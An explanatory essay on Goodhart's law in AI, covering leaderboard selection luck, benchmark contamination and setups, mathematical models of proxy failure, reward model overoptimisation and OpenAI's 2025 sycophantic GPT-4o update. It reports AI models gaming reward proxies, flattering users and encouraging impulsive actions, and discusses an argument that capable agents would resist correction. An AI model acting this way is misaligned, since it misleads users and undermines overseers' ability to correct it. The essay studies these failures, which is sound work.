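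In one experiment, researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model on a leaderboard that rates models by user votes. One copy was rated 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11, so a 17-point gap between identical models is unremarkable. At that precision, the highest-rated of 27 equally good variants would be rated about 22 points too high on average. On the usual rating scale, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of votes. Users would hardly notice that difference, but it can move a model past several rivals.

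Real variants are not all equally good, and picking the best one is a sensible way to develop a model. If their true levels have a standard deviation of τ and the measurement errors σ, the share of the winner's lead over the average variant that reflects real quality is

τ²/(τ² + σ²).

If the variants' true scores and the measurement noise both have a standard deviation of 11 points, the best of 27 variants scores about 31 points above the average, and half of that lead is luck. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from selection, but they report it as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Neither figure reliably measures inflation alone, because the simulated variants differ in quality.

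The leaderboard's operators replied that every developer was welcome to submit models, so it was not unfair for one company to test more than another. They also said it made no sense to publish scores for unreleased models that the public could not try. The first argument holds only if all developers knew about private testing, and the study found no private variants from academic laboratories. Neither argument addresses the luck in the winning score, which the operators could remove by rating the released model only on votes cast after the developer chose it. Singh and colleagues instead proposed publishing every result and limiting the number of private variants, for example to three at a time.

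Private testing also gives a developer more of the users' questions to train on. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a test with similar questions from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. The model improved by training for one kind of test, without having seen the answers in advance.

On a fixed benchmark, luck usually creates smaller score differences between variants of one model than the table suggests, because the variants answer the same questions and make many of the same mistakes. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 such variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the variants are.

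They also checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six benchmarks. In 391 pairs, the gap was too small to show that the higher model was better, even assuming nobody had picked the best of several variants. Any ranking of hundreds of models will have many near-ties, so this doesn't make the whole list meaningless, but moving up one place is rarely evidence that a model is better.

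### The same model under different conditions

A benchmark score also depends on the software around the model, which supplies its instructions, tools and memory. Brand and Denain got 33% on SWE-bench Verified from a version of DeepSeek's R1 model. DeepSeek had reported 57.6% for the same version with different software. Some models in Brand and Denain's tests often failed to operate the tools provided, which lowered their scores regardless of how well they could program. Zhang and colleagues had to raise a default limit on answer length because it cut models off partway through their reasoning.

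The largest recent dispute concerns ARC-AGI-3, in which a model plays unfamiliar two-dimensional games without being told the rules or the goal. The score compares how many moves the model needs with how many people need. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one.

The setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising long histories raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, while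 the model produced about a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives results for GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

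The model scored higher on the adapted setup with no extra reasoning than on the standard setup at maximum effort. Its 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for its best standard run.

The higher score looks much more like the result of proper elicitation (getting a system to show an ability it already has) than of inflation. The adapter contains no hints about the games and uses features that OpenAI offers to its customers. Few people would judge a chess player by games in which she forgot her plan after every move. The higher score is also more relevant to a company that will run the model with these features switched on.

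The standard setup is still useful for comparing models from different companies because it treats them all alike. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on that setup with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. It is a mistake, however, to compare one model's adapted score with another's standard score. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the adapted score of 99.9%, which many news reports compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard setup. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this comparison itself. The like-for-like rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still enormous. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score.

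Developers can also select the settings that give the best score. The 99.9% was the highest of six adapted runs, though the lowest was 96.7%, so the choice made little difference. *Fortune* discovered that OpenAI's launch figures had changed after publication, according to TNW. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one security benchmark rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, at a level of reasoning that OpenAI doesn't sell. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call it "benchmaxxing" when developers rerun tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation, that settings and grading often change in the last hours before a launch. Readers can't tell the two apart unless the company states what it changed.

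### When the top scores bunch together

Small distortions matter more as the best models' scores converge. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are near the highest achievable score and their results no longer reliably distinguish them. Their saturation index is

exp[−(Δ/SE)²],

where Δ is the gap between the first and fifth models and SE is the standard error of that gap. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which the study counts as high saturation.

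That count depends heavily on the number of questions used to calculate the error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the researchers calculated it as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions. Suppose the top model scores 90% and the fifth-best 87% on a test of 2,500 questions. Treating the test as having 50 questions gives a saturation index of 0.80, which counts as high, while using all 2,500 gives almost zero. When the researchers tried the full number, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order from most to least saturated changed little.

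The index also doesn't account for how close scores are to the ceiling, so it can be high when the best models all do equally badly. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, as did those with fewer questions, though the second result comes partly from the formula itself. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age.

Saturation is good news if the test is valid and models have learned what it measures, but the test is then no longer useful for choosing between them. If the leading models are two points apart and the standard error is one point, picking the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants could produce the whole lead.

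### Hidden, refreshed and independent tests

Keeping the questions secret is the obvious protection against contamination. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and they warn against relying on secrecy alone. Their finding is weak evidence about secrecy, because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private and because models can also reach the top of a secret test by getting better. Comparing scores on secret and public questions of equal difficulty would be a more direct check.

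Keeping a test secret also prevents outsiders from correcting its answer key. FutureHouse could challenge the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam because the questions were public. OpenAI now favours privately written tests, such as its GDPval benchmark, in which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results. If the company that makes a model also keeps the test secret, the public has to trust the company about both the model and the test.

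A test can have some of the benefits of both secrecy and openness. Zhang and colleagues kept their mathematics problems secret but promised to publish them by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%. They also held back a few extra problems in case the main set leaked when they sent it to companies' models. Alternatively, the owner of a secret test could give outside experts 100 random questions to check. If the experts found ten faulty ones, the error rate for the whole test would be about 10%, give or take six points. The owner could then publish those 100 questions and replace them.

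Replacing questions regularly limits memorisation, but a new edition may be easier or harder than the last, so someone has to check its difficulty on people and older models, as Zhang's team did. New questions also don't prevent selection. Chatbot Arena's users wrote new questions every day, but developers could still publish only their best variant.

An independent tester can deal with selection and setup by choosing the settings in advance and reporting every run. It can't remove questions from a model's memory, so it also needs new ones. TNW reports that Artificial Analysis added more private tests to its index the day after GPT-6 Astra's launch.

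### How much progress survives fresh questions

The large gains on ARC-AGI-3 are mostly real. On the standard setup, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, GPT-6 Astra 62.7% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%. ARC Prize doesn't publish the games it uses for its main results, and a model can't complete them by reciting answers. Developers may have trained their models on similar games, but the models still had to work out new rules.

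Unsolved problems are an even better protection against contamination, because there is no answer to leak. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, and Faisal mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. But these results don't give a success rate, because people hear much more about the problems models solve than the ones they fail to solve.

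There is less evidence for everyday programming. Nobody has published a matched set of new tasks for SWE-bench Verified, as Zhang's team did for GSM8K, so the share of its scores that comes from memory is unknown. The 31 suspicious tasks could explain a rise from 78% to 80% on such a benchmark, but a rise from 20% to 80% is far too large for them to explain.

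## Why optimising a proxy can stop helping and then do harm

Memorised answers and lucky leaderboard results raise a score without making the model any worse. Under some conditions, though, pushing a proxy higher lowers the goal itself. Researchers have worked out several of these conditions mathematically, usually starting from the equation

M = G + error,

where G is the goal, M is the proxy and the error is whatever separates them. For a pupil, G might be mathematical ability, M the exam mark, and the error the effect of luck, neat handwriting or copying from a neighbour. To optimise is to search through candidates, such as pupils, plans or versions of a model, for one with a high M. Whether this also finds a high G depends on how large the errors can get and whether they are related to the goal.

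### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failures. Regressional failure happens whenever the proxy M and the goal G are imperfectly correlated, because searching for high values of M also favours large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone and ends up with players whose skill is, on average, less exceptional than their height.

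In extremal failure, the relationship between M and G changes outside the usual range. A houseplant grows better with more water within the range most owners give it, but ten times as much will rot its roots. *Embedded Agency* treats this kind of failure as especially worrying because the change can be sharp and come with little warning.

Causal failure occurs when somebody raises the proxy M without affecting the goal G. Good health goes with a normal thermometer reading, but cooling the thermometer under a tap doesn't cure a fever. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises adversarial failure as people gaming the proxy. If a search engine ranks websites by how many other sites link to them, some site owners will buy links.

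Regressional failure is the easiest to correct, because anyone who knows the typical size of the errors can calculate how much to discount a high score.

### When more searching always helps

Suppose G and the error are independent, have a mean of zero and follow normal distributions (bell curves). The best straight-line prediction of G from M has a slope equal to the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. The error is unrelated to G, so that covariance is just var(G), and var(M) is var(G) + var(error). With normal distributions the straight line gives the exact expected value:

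E[G | M = m] = m × var(G) / [var(G) + var(error)].

The share of a winning leaderboard score that reflects real quality follows the same formula.

With 1,000 candidates and a variance of 1 for both G and the error, M has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top value of M is about 4.6. The expected G of that candidate is half of this, or 2.3. The highest G among the 1,000 is about 3.2, and it usually belongs to another candidate.

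The candidate with the highest proxy score M has an expected goal value of about half that score, but searching more candidates still helps. With a million candidates, the highest M is about 6.9 and that candidate's expected goal value is about 3.4.

The proxy gets worse at ranking the remaining candidates. The correlation between M and G is 0.71 across all candidates but only about 0.3 among the top 1%. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that this correlation falls towards zero as the selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly.

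### When the error has a heavy tail

Extreme values are so rare in a normal distribution that two large values are far more likely than one enormous one. If G and the error are both normally distributed with a variance of 1, an M of 20 therefore most likely comes from a G of 10 and an error of 10. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error's probability falls with the fourth power of its size, an error of 20 is only 16 times less likely than an error of 10. An M of 20 then almost always comes from an error of about 20 and an ordinary value of G.

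For example, suppose G is still normal but the error x has the density 2/[π(1 + x²)²]. This density also has a mean of zero and a variance of 1, so M and G still have a correlation of 0.71.

| Number of candidates | Best goal available | Expected goal of the top scorer, normal error | Expected goal of the top scorer, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
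| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 0.06 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the expected goal rises with the score at first and then falls. It is about 1.5 when M is 3, 1.0 when M is 5 and 0.4 when M is 10. Someone who took a small sample would see mostly the rising part of the curve.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. If the proxy's error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of the goal returns to its average across all candidates as the required proxy score rises. In the limit, selecting for a high score is no better than choosing a candidate at random.

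### Weak, strong and benign forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify these outcomes by the correlation between the proxy M and the goal G among the top-scoring candidates. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, this correlation approaches zero, so further optimisation is useless. In the strong form, it becomes negative, so further optimisation does harm.

A goal whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 can show either form, depending on how the error is distributed. If the error follows an exponential distribution, the goal's expected value rises and then stays level. If the error follows a power law (a common heavy-tailed distribution), the expected value rises and then drops sharply back to the average of all candidates.

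The difference comes from how far candidates overshoot a threshold. Among errors that exceed a threshold, the average excess is the same for any threshold if the errors are exponential, but grows with the threshold if they follow a power law. Suppose the density of the error falls with its fourth power and a candidate needs an M of at least 11 to succeed. Candidates with a G of 1 need an error of at least 10, and those that succeed have an average M of 16. Candidates with a G of 0 need an error of at least 11, and those that succeed have an average M of 16.5. Among successful candidates, those with lower G therefore tend to have higher M.

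El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough warning from this case. If ρ is the overall correlation between M and G, it may be counterproductive to select a smaller share of candidates than

√(1/ρ² − 1).

If the correlation between the proxy and the goal is 0.9, the smallest top share of candidates that can be selected safely is nearly half. At 0.99 it is 14%, and selecting only the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995.

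These figures would rule out most hiring and university admissions, but they apply only when the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law. In one of the paper's calculations, where both the goal and the error followed power laws, the harm began only at a selection rate of about one in four million. If the goal has the heavier tail, an extreme score nearly always means an extreme value of the goal, so the proxy becomes more reliable for the highest scores.

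All of this assumes that the error is independent of the goal, which is often untrue. Weak pupils have more reason to copy than strong ones, for example. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. They also add a benign form and redefine the other two by what happens to the goal:

| Outcome as M rises | Correlation among top scorers | Expected goal |
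|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not specified | Falls to its minimum |

Under these definitions, the example with normal errors counts as benign because the goal keeps rising. The heavy-tailed example counts as weak because the goal falls only to its average, although the decline would count as strong under the 2024 definitions.

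For normal distributions, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that a relationship between goal and error changes the amount of benefit but not its direction, provided the goal varies more than the error. If a is the variance of G, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, the expected goal among candidates with M above a high threshold m is about

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a threshold of 10 gives an expected goal of about 6.7 when c is zero, 6.2 when c is 0.3 and 7.8 when c is −0.3. If the error varies more than the goal, the slope can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of M lowers the expected goal by a quarter of a point. But that proxy is negatively correlated with the goal from the start, so a check on a random sample would detect the negative correlation.

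The harm is far greater in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's heavy-tailed example, where the goal is never negative and averages 1, and candidates with the lowest goals are the most likely to have enormous errors. In one version, the expected goal among candidates whose proxy score M is above 20 is about 0.0025. It would be about 1.1 if the error had the same overall distribution but were independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also prove that if the goal has no minimum, the harm can be unlimited, even when the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal.

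Light tails don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that measures G exactly, except for mediocre candidates with a G between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre candidates, so the expected goal stops growing. (They put its limit at 0, but it should be 1, because the better mediocre candidates need a smaller error to reach the top.)

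A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how the error in a measure can come to depend on the system being optimised. A recommendation algorithm shows a user 100 items in turn, and what the user asks for drifts towards what the algorithm has already shown. The designers' measure of satisfaction underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. Yet the version with the highest measured satisfaction had a true value of only 986, while the best available was 56,539. The researchers chose the simulation's settings, so the result shows only that optimising a measure can fail this badly despite a high correlation, not that it usually does.

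### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reach a similar conclusion without any random error. In their model:

1. People value several attributes of the world and want more of each.
2. The proxy counts only some of them.
3. The attributes compete for limited resources, so at some point more of one means less of another.
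4. An AI system keeps changing the world in ways that raise the proxy.

If the system settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits must be at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could take a little from an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state wouldn't be final.

In their example, a website's designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, and add up the four for a total. Users' attention and space on the page are limited, so the squares of the four values may not add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Here is one path the system could take from an invented starting point:

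| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system corrects a real shortage of revenue and engagement, so the designers have good reason to be pleased. Total value then falls while the proxy continues to rise. The last small gain in the proxy, from 14.0 to 14.1, reduces total value by nearly two points.

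The loss is limited here because no attribute can drop below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the total will eventually fall below any chosen level if two conditions hold. The first is that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns usually satisfy the first condition, because the tenth unit of revenue is worth less than the first, while the last remaining unit of well-being is worth a lot.

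The theorem applies to any incomplete proxy, however well its designers chose the attributes. But it assumes that every attribute competes with the others. A hospital that reduces infections through more frequent handwashing may also improve outcomes it doesn't measure, but the model doesn't allow attributes to rise together like this once resources are fully used.

A proxy can also do harm by rewarding a step towards the goal as well as the goal itself. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can earn a large reward by reaching its final goal, but must then spend a long time in a state that gives little reward. If the proxy adds a small reward for an intermediate step, the agent gets a higher average proxy reward by staying at that step forever than by going on to the goal. Similarly, a company that pays its sales staff a little for every customer meeting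 might lead them to keep holding meetings instead of closing sales.

### When a proxy can never mislead

A designer might hope to avoid all this with a proxy that leaves out details but never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, investigate when this is possible. They consider policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and call two reward functions hackable if there are policies A and B such that

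J₁(A) < J₁(B) and J₂(A) > J₂(B),

where J₁ and J₂ are the average total rewards under the two functions. If no such pair exists, raising one reward can never lower the other.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which the owner values more. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom ignores the kitchen but is unhackable, because whenever it ranks one set of rooms above another, the owner values the higher-ranked set at least as much.

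This safety disappears if the robot may act at random. Suppose policy A always cleans only the attic, while policy B always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The proxy gives A 1 point and B 0.5, but the owner values A at 1 and B at 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that once a robot may use any mixture of actions, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same reward. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't change this. But if the robot must choose from a finite list of policies, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of the true reward.

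Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only conflict is that some extremely good policy gets a low proxy score. A dishwashing robot's proxy could be hackable because it gives a low score to a policy that cures climate change, though the robot is unlikely to find that policy. The definition also ignores how large the conflict is and whether training would reach it. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for every policy, but it does not estimate how often hacking will happen.

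### An argument for limiting general-purpose AI

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use results of this kind to argue that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. Their argument has five steps:

1. Training never satisfies its objective exactly, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and the search for the best model is incomplete.
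2. The objective is itself a proxy, because nobody can write down everything people want.
3. The error can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves open. It is therefore unlikely to have a thinner tail than the goal, and harm under strong optimisation is a "plausible default".
4. Nobody can locate the point in advance at which the harm begins.
5. Capable agents will tend to seek resources and resist correction, since both help with almost any objective, so passing that point could be irreversible.

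Few would dispute that training is imperfect and objectives are incomplete, but this is only weak support for the claim that errors have heavy tails. An error with many sources can have a thin tail, and the sum of many small independent errors usually approaches a normal distribution. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical results cover only specific families of distributions. Two of these results also point to milder outcomes, since the goal can keep rising indefinitely when errors are normal, and an independent heavy-tailed error returns the goal to its average but not below it.

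Kwa and colleagues tested for heavy tails in the scores from two open reward models, which are trained to score a language model's answers. The scores looked light-tailed in most of the tests, though one test on random text was ambiguous. This is reassuring about the tails, but optimisation can still do harm, because researchers have run experiments in which real quality fell as reward scores rose. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments were related to quality.

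Developers could also cap the score so that no single error can dominate it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain why this may not be enough. The error is M − G, so if the goal G can take disastrously low values, the error can be enormous even when M never exceeds 10. Whether a cap is enough therefore depends on how bad the outcomes can be. They are probably not very bad for a system that writes product descriptions, but a cap offers little protection when a system runs a power grid and its failures can be disastrous.

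If nobody can locate the danger point, nobody can tell whether a proposed limit is below it. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping the optimisation early, with a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity, but they give no way to calculate either. When failures are reversible, developers can check the goal directly on a sample of outcomes and stop when the results start to worsen. The case for setting a limit in advance therefore relies heavily on the possibility of irreversible loss of control. That possibility comes from a separate theory about how capable agents behave, not from the mathematics of proxies.

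Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, offer a more formal case for a similar conclusion. They ask how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain for a highly capable agent to pursue it safely. In their simplest version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. If v is the required probability of a safe outcome, s the share of outcomes that are safe and p the chance that any given outcome is attainable, the proxy needs at least

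(1/p) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))] bits.

The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable and has to provide for many alternatives. With v = 0.9, s = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the minimum is about 5.5 million bits, or 0.7 megabytes, which is roughly the text of a long novel. A company could easily supply that much. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody has measured s or p for a real system, so people can use the theorem to argue for either optimism or alarm.

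The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. But people and AI models do generalise, for example from one blackout to the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the number of groups would still be huge, but they leave most forms of generalisation to later work. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) makes the related point that none of the earlier research it discusses, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, directly addresses which models would be informative about whether Goodhart's law could lead to human extinction.

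### Limiting the optimisation

In the heavy-tailed example, the expected goal is highest when M is about 3, so a designer should choose a candidate with that score over higher-scoring ones. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this that they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, optimising even a proxy with very little information about people's preferences can do better than not optimising at all, if its designers choose the proxy well and apply the right amount of pressure. The theorem guarantees that such an amount exists but doesn't give its size. To find it, designers need to know the shape of the error's tail or measure the real goal repeatedly.

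AI developers often limit optimisation by penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. How well this works depends on how likely the proxy is to make very large errors. Suppose that once in a million attempts a model gives an answer that the proxy overrates by 1,000, and that the proxy scores every other answer correctly, so its errors have a standard deviation of 1. Training that raises the frequency of this answer to one in 100 inflates the average score by about 10, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, raising their average by 10 would take a KL divergence of at least 50. A penalty just large enough to prevent the second change would barely discourage the first.

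Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the risk of optimising a proxy without requiring knowledge of the tail. The designer starts with a set of normally acceptable actions, such as things a human employee might do, and ranks them by the proxy. The system then picks at random from the top share q instead of taking the highest-ranked action. With q = 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as in the original set. So if one in a million of the original actions is disastrous, the chance of picking a disastrous action is at most one in 10,000, whatever the proxy's errors.

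In the heavy-tailed example, picking at random from the top 1% gives an expected goal of about 1.2, compared with 0.06 for picking the best of a million. If the error is normal, the same rule does worse than picking the best, giving 1.9 instead of 3.4. The designer also has to know that disasters are rare enough in the original set for a hundredfold increase to be tolerable. And if hardly any employee would think of the best plan, a quantiliser will hardly ever choose it.

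### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies for omitted attributes. One is for the system to leave everything outside the proxy exactly as it was. Any gain in a suitable proxy would then be a real gain. But the system would need a list of the things to leave alone, and a designer who had that list could have included those things in the proxy.

The other remedy is to revise the proxy as the world changes. At each stage, people choose the attributes where a little more of the limited resources would do the most good. In the website example, they would start with revenue and engagement, because both are scarce. When all four attributes reach 5, for a total of 20, they should stop, because shifting resources no longer helps. They don't need to know the final state in advance, but they need to notice which attributes have become scarce, including those that are hard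 to measure.

The guarantee also requires the system to be efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only to improve one that the proxy includes. A system that might destroy much well-being for a trivial gain in revenue could do unlimited damage before people first revised the proxy, so it would be safest never to switch it on. The system must also change the world slowly enough for people to revise the proxy in time, and it must not stop them from revising it.

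## What happens when AI systems are trained to raise a proxy

AI developers raise proxies deliberately, mostly through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. After many repetitions, the model gets good at whatever earns a high score, which may differ from what the developer wanted.

The scores come from two main sources. For tasks with checkable results, such as programming, software runs automatic tests and rewards the model for passing them. For open-ended tasks, such as writing a tactful email, developers build a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which answers people would prefer:

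1. A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. After thousands of such choices, the developer fits the reward model so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the scores it gives the two answers. If A scores one point more than B, this predicts that a person will choose A 73% of the time.
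3. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write answers with higher scores.

The person's choice is a proxy for the answer's quality, and the reward model's score is a proxy for the person's choice. Training can exploit errors in either proxy.

### Replacing the human raters with a model

To find out when a rising score stops helping people, a researcher would have to keep asking people about new answers throughout training, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the goal. They trained smaller reward models, which served as the proxies, on 90,000 examples of the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

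They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, without any further training. The other method was reinforcement learning. To compare different amounts of optimisation, they used

d = √KL,

where KL is the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. It is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. So d measures how far the model has moved from where it started. For best-of-n, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly with n.

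The gold score, set to 0 for the original model, followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gains and β how strongly further optimisation erodes them. The best-of-n curve has a slope of α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), halfway to the point where the whole gain has disappeared. By the same method, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n gives these results:

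| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers. Increasing the number of answers 43-fold, from 1,400 to 60,000, makes the chosen one slightly worse.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results when they tested it at n = 60,000. Larger reward models gave higher peak gold scores. More training data generally helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance.

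If the proxy's errors were independent of quality and both followed normal distributions, the gold score would never fall, so its fall helps show what kind of error is involved. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal failure, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer.

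The experiment leaves out errors in human ratings. The gold model is a proxy too, and people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Training against real ratings can therefore go wrong even when the reward model predicts them perfectly.

### Whether the curves have held up

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later supported the general shape for methods that adjust a language model directly from people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. The team measured quality by GPT-4's judgements. A correction that discouraged long answers did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

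Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with newer models and asked how the amount of rating data affects the result. They prove that, if the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, M comparisons and a divergence of K can raise average quality by at most about

σ√(2 min{K, log(pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given request. When K is the smaller term, the limit rises with √K, as in the early part of Gao's best-of-n curve. Once K exceeds log(pM), there is too little information in the ratings for further optimisation to be useful.

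In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score closely followed √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This implies that more comparisons help slowly, since √log M rises by only 40% across that 500-fold range. For the smallest proxy, however, log M fitted almost equally well, explaining 99.0% of the variation compared with 99.2% for √log M. The team selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, so they did not test the curve for reinforcement learning.

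In all of the experiments, quality rose quickly and then leveled off or fell. The evidence for any exact formula for the fall is weaker, and all of the experiments used AI models as the final judge.

### Flattery in ChatGPT

The problem affected real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

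OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

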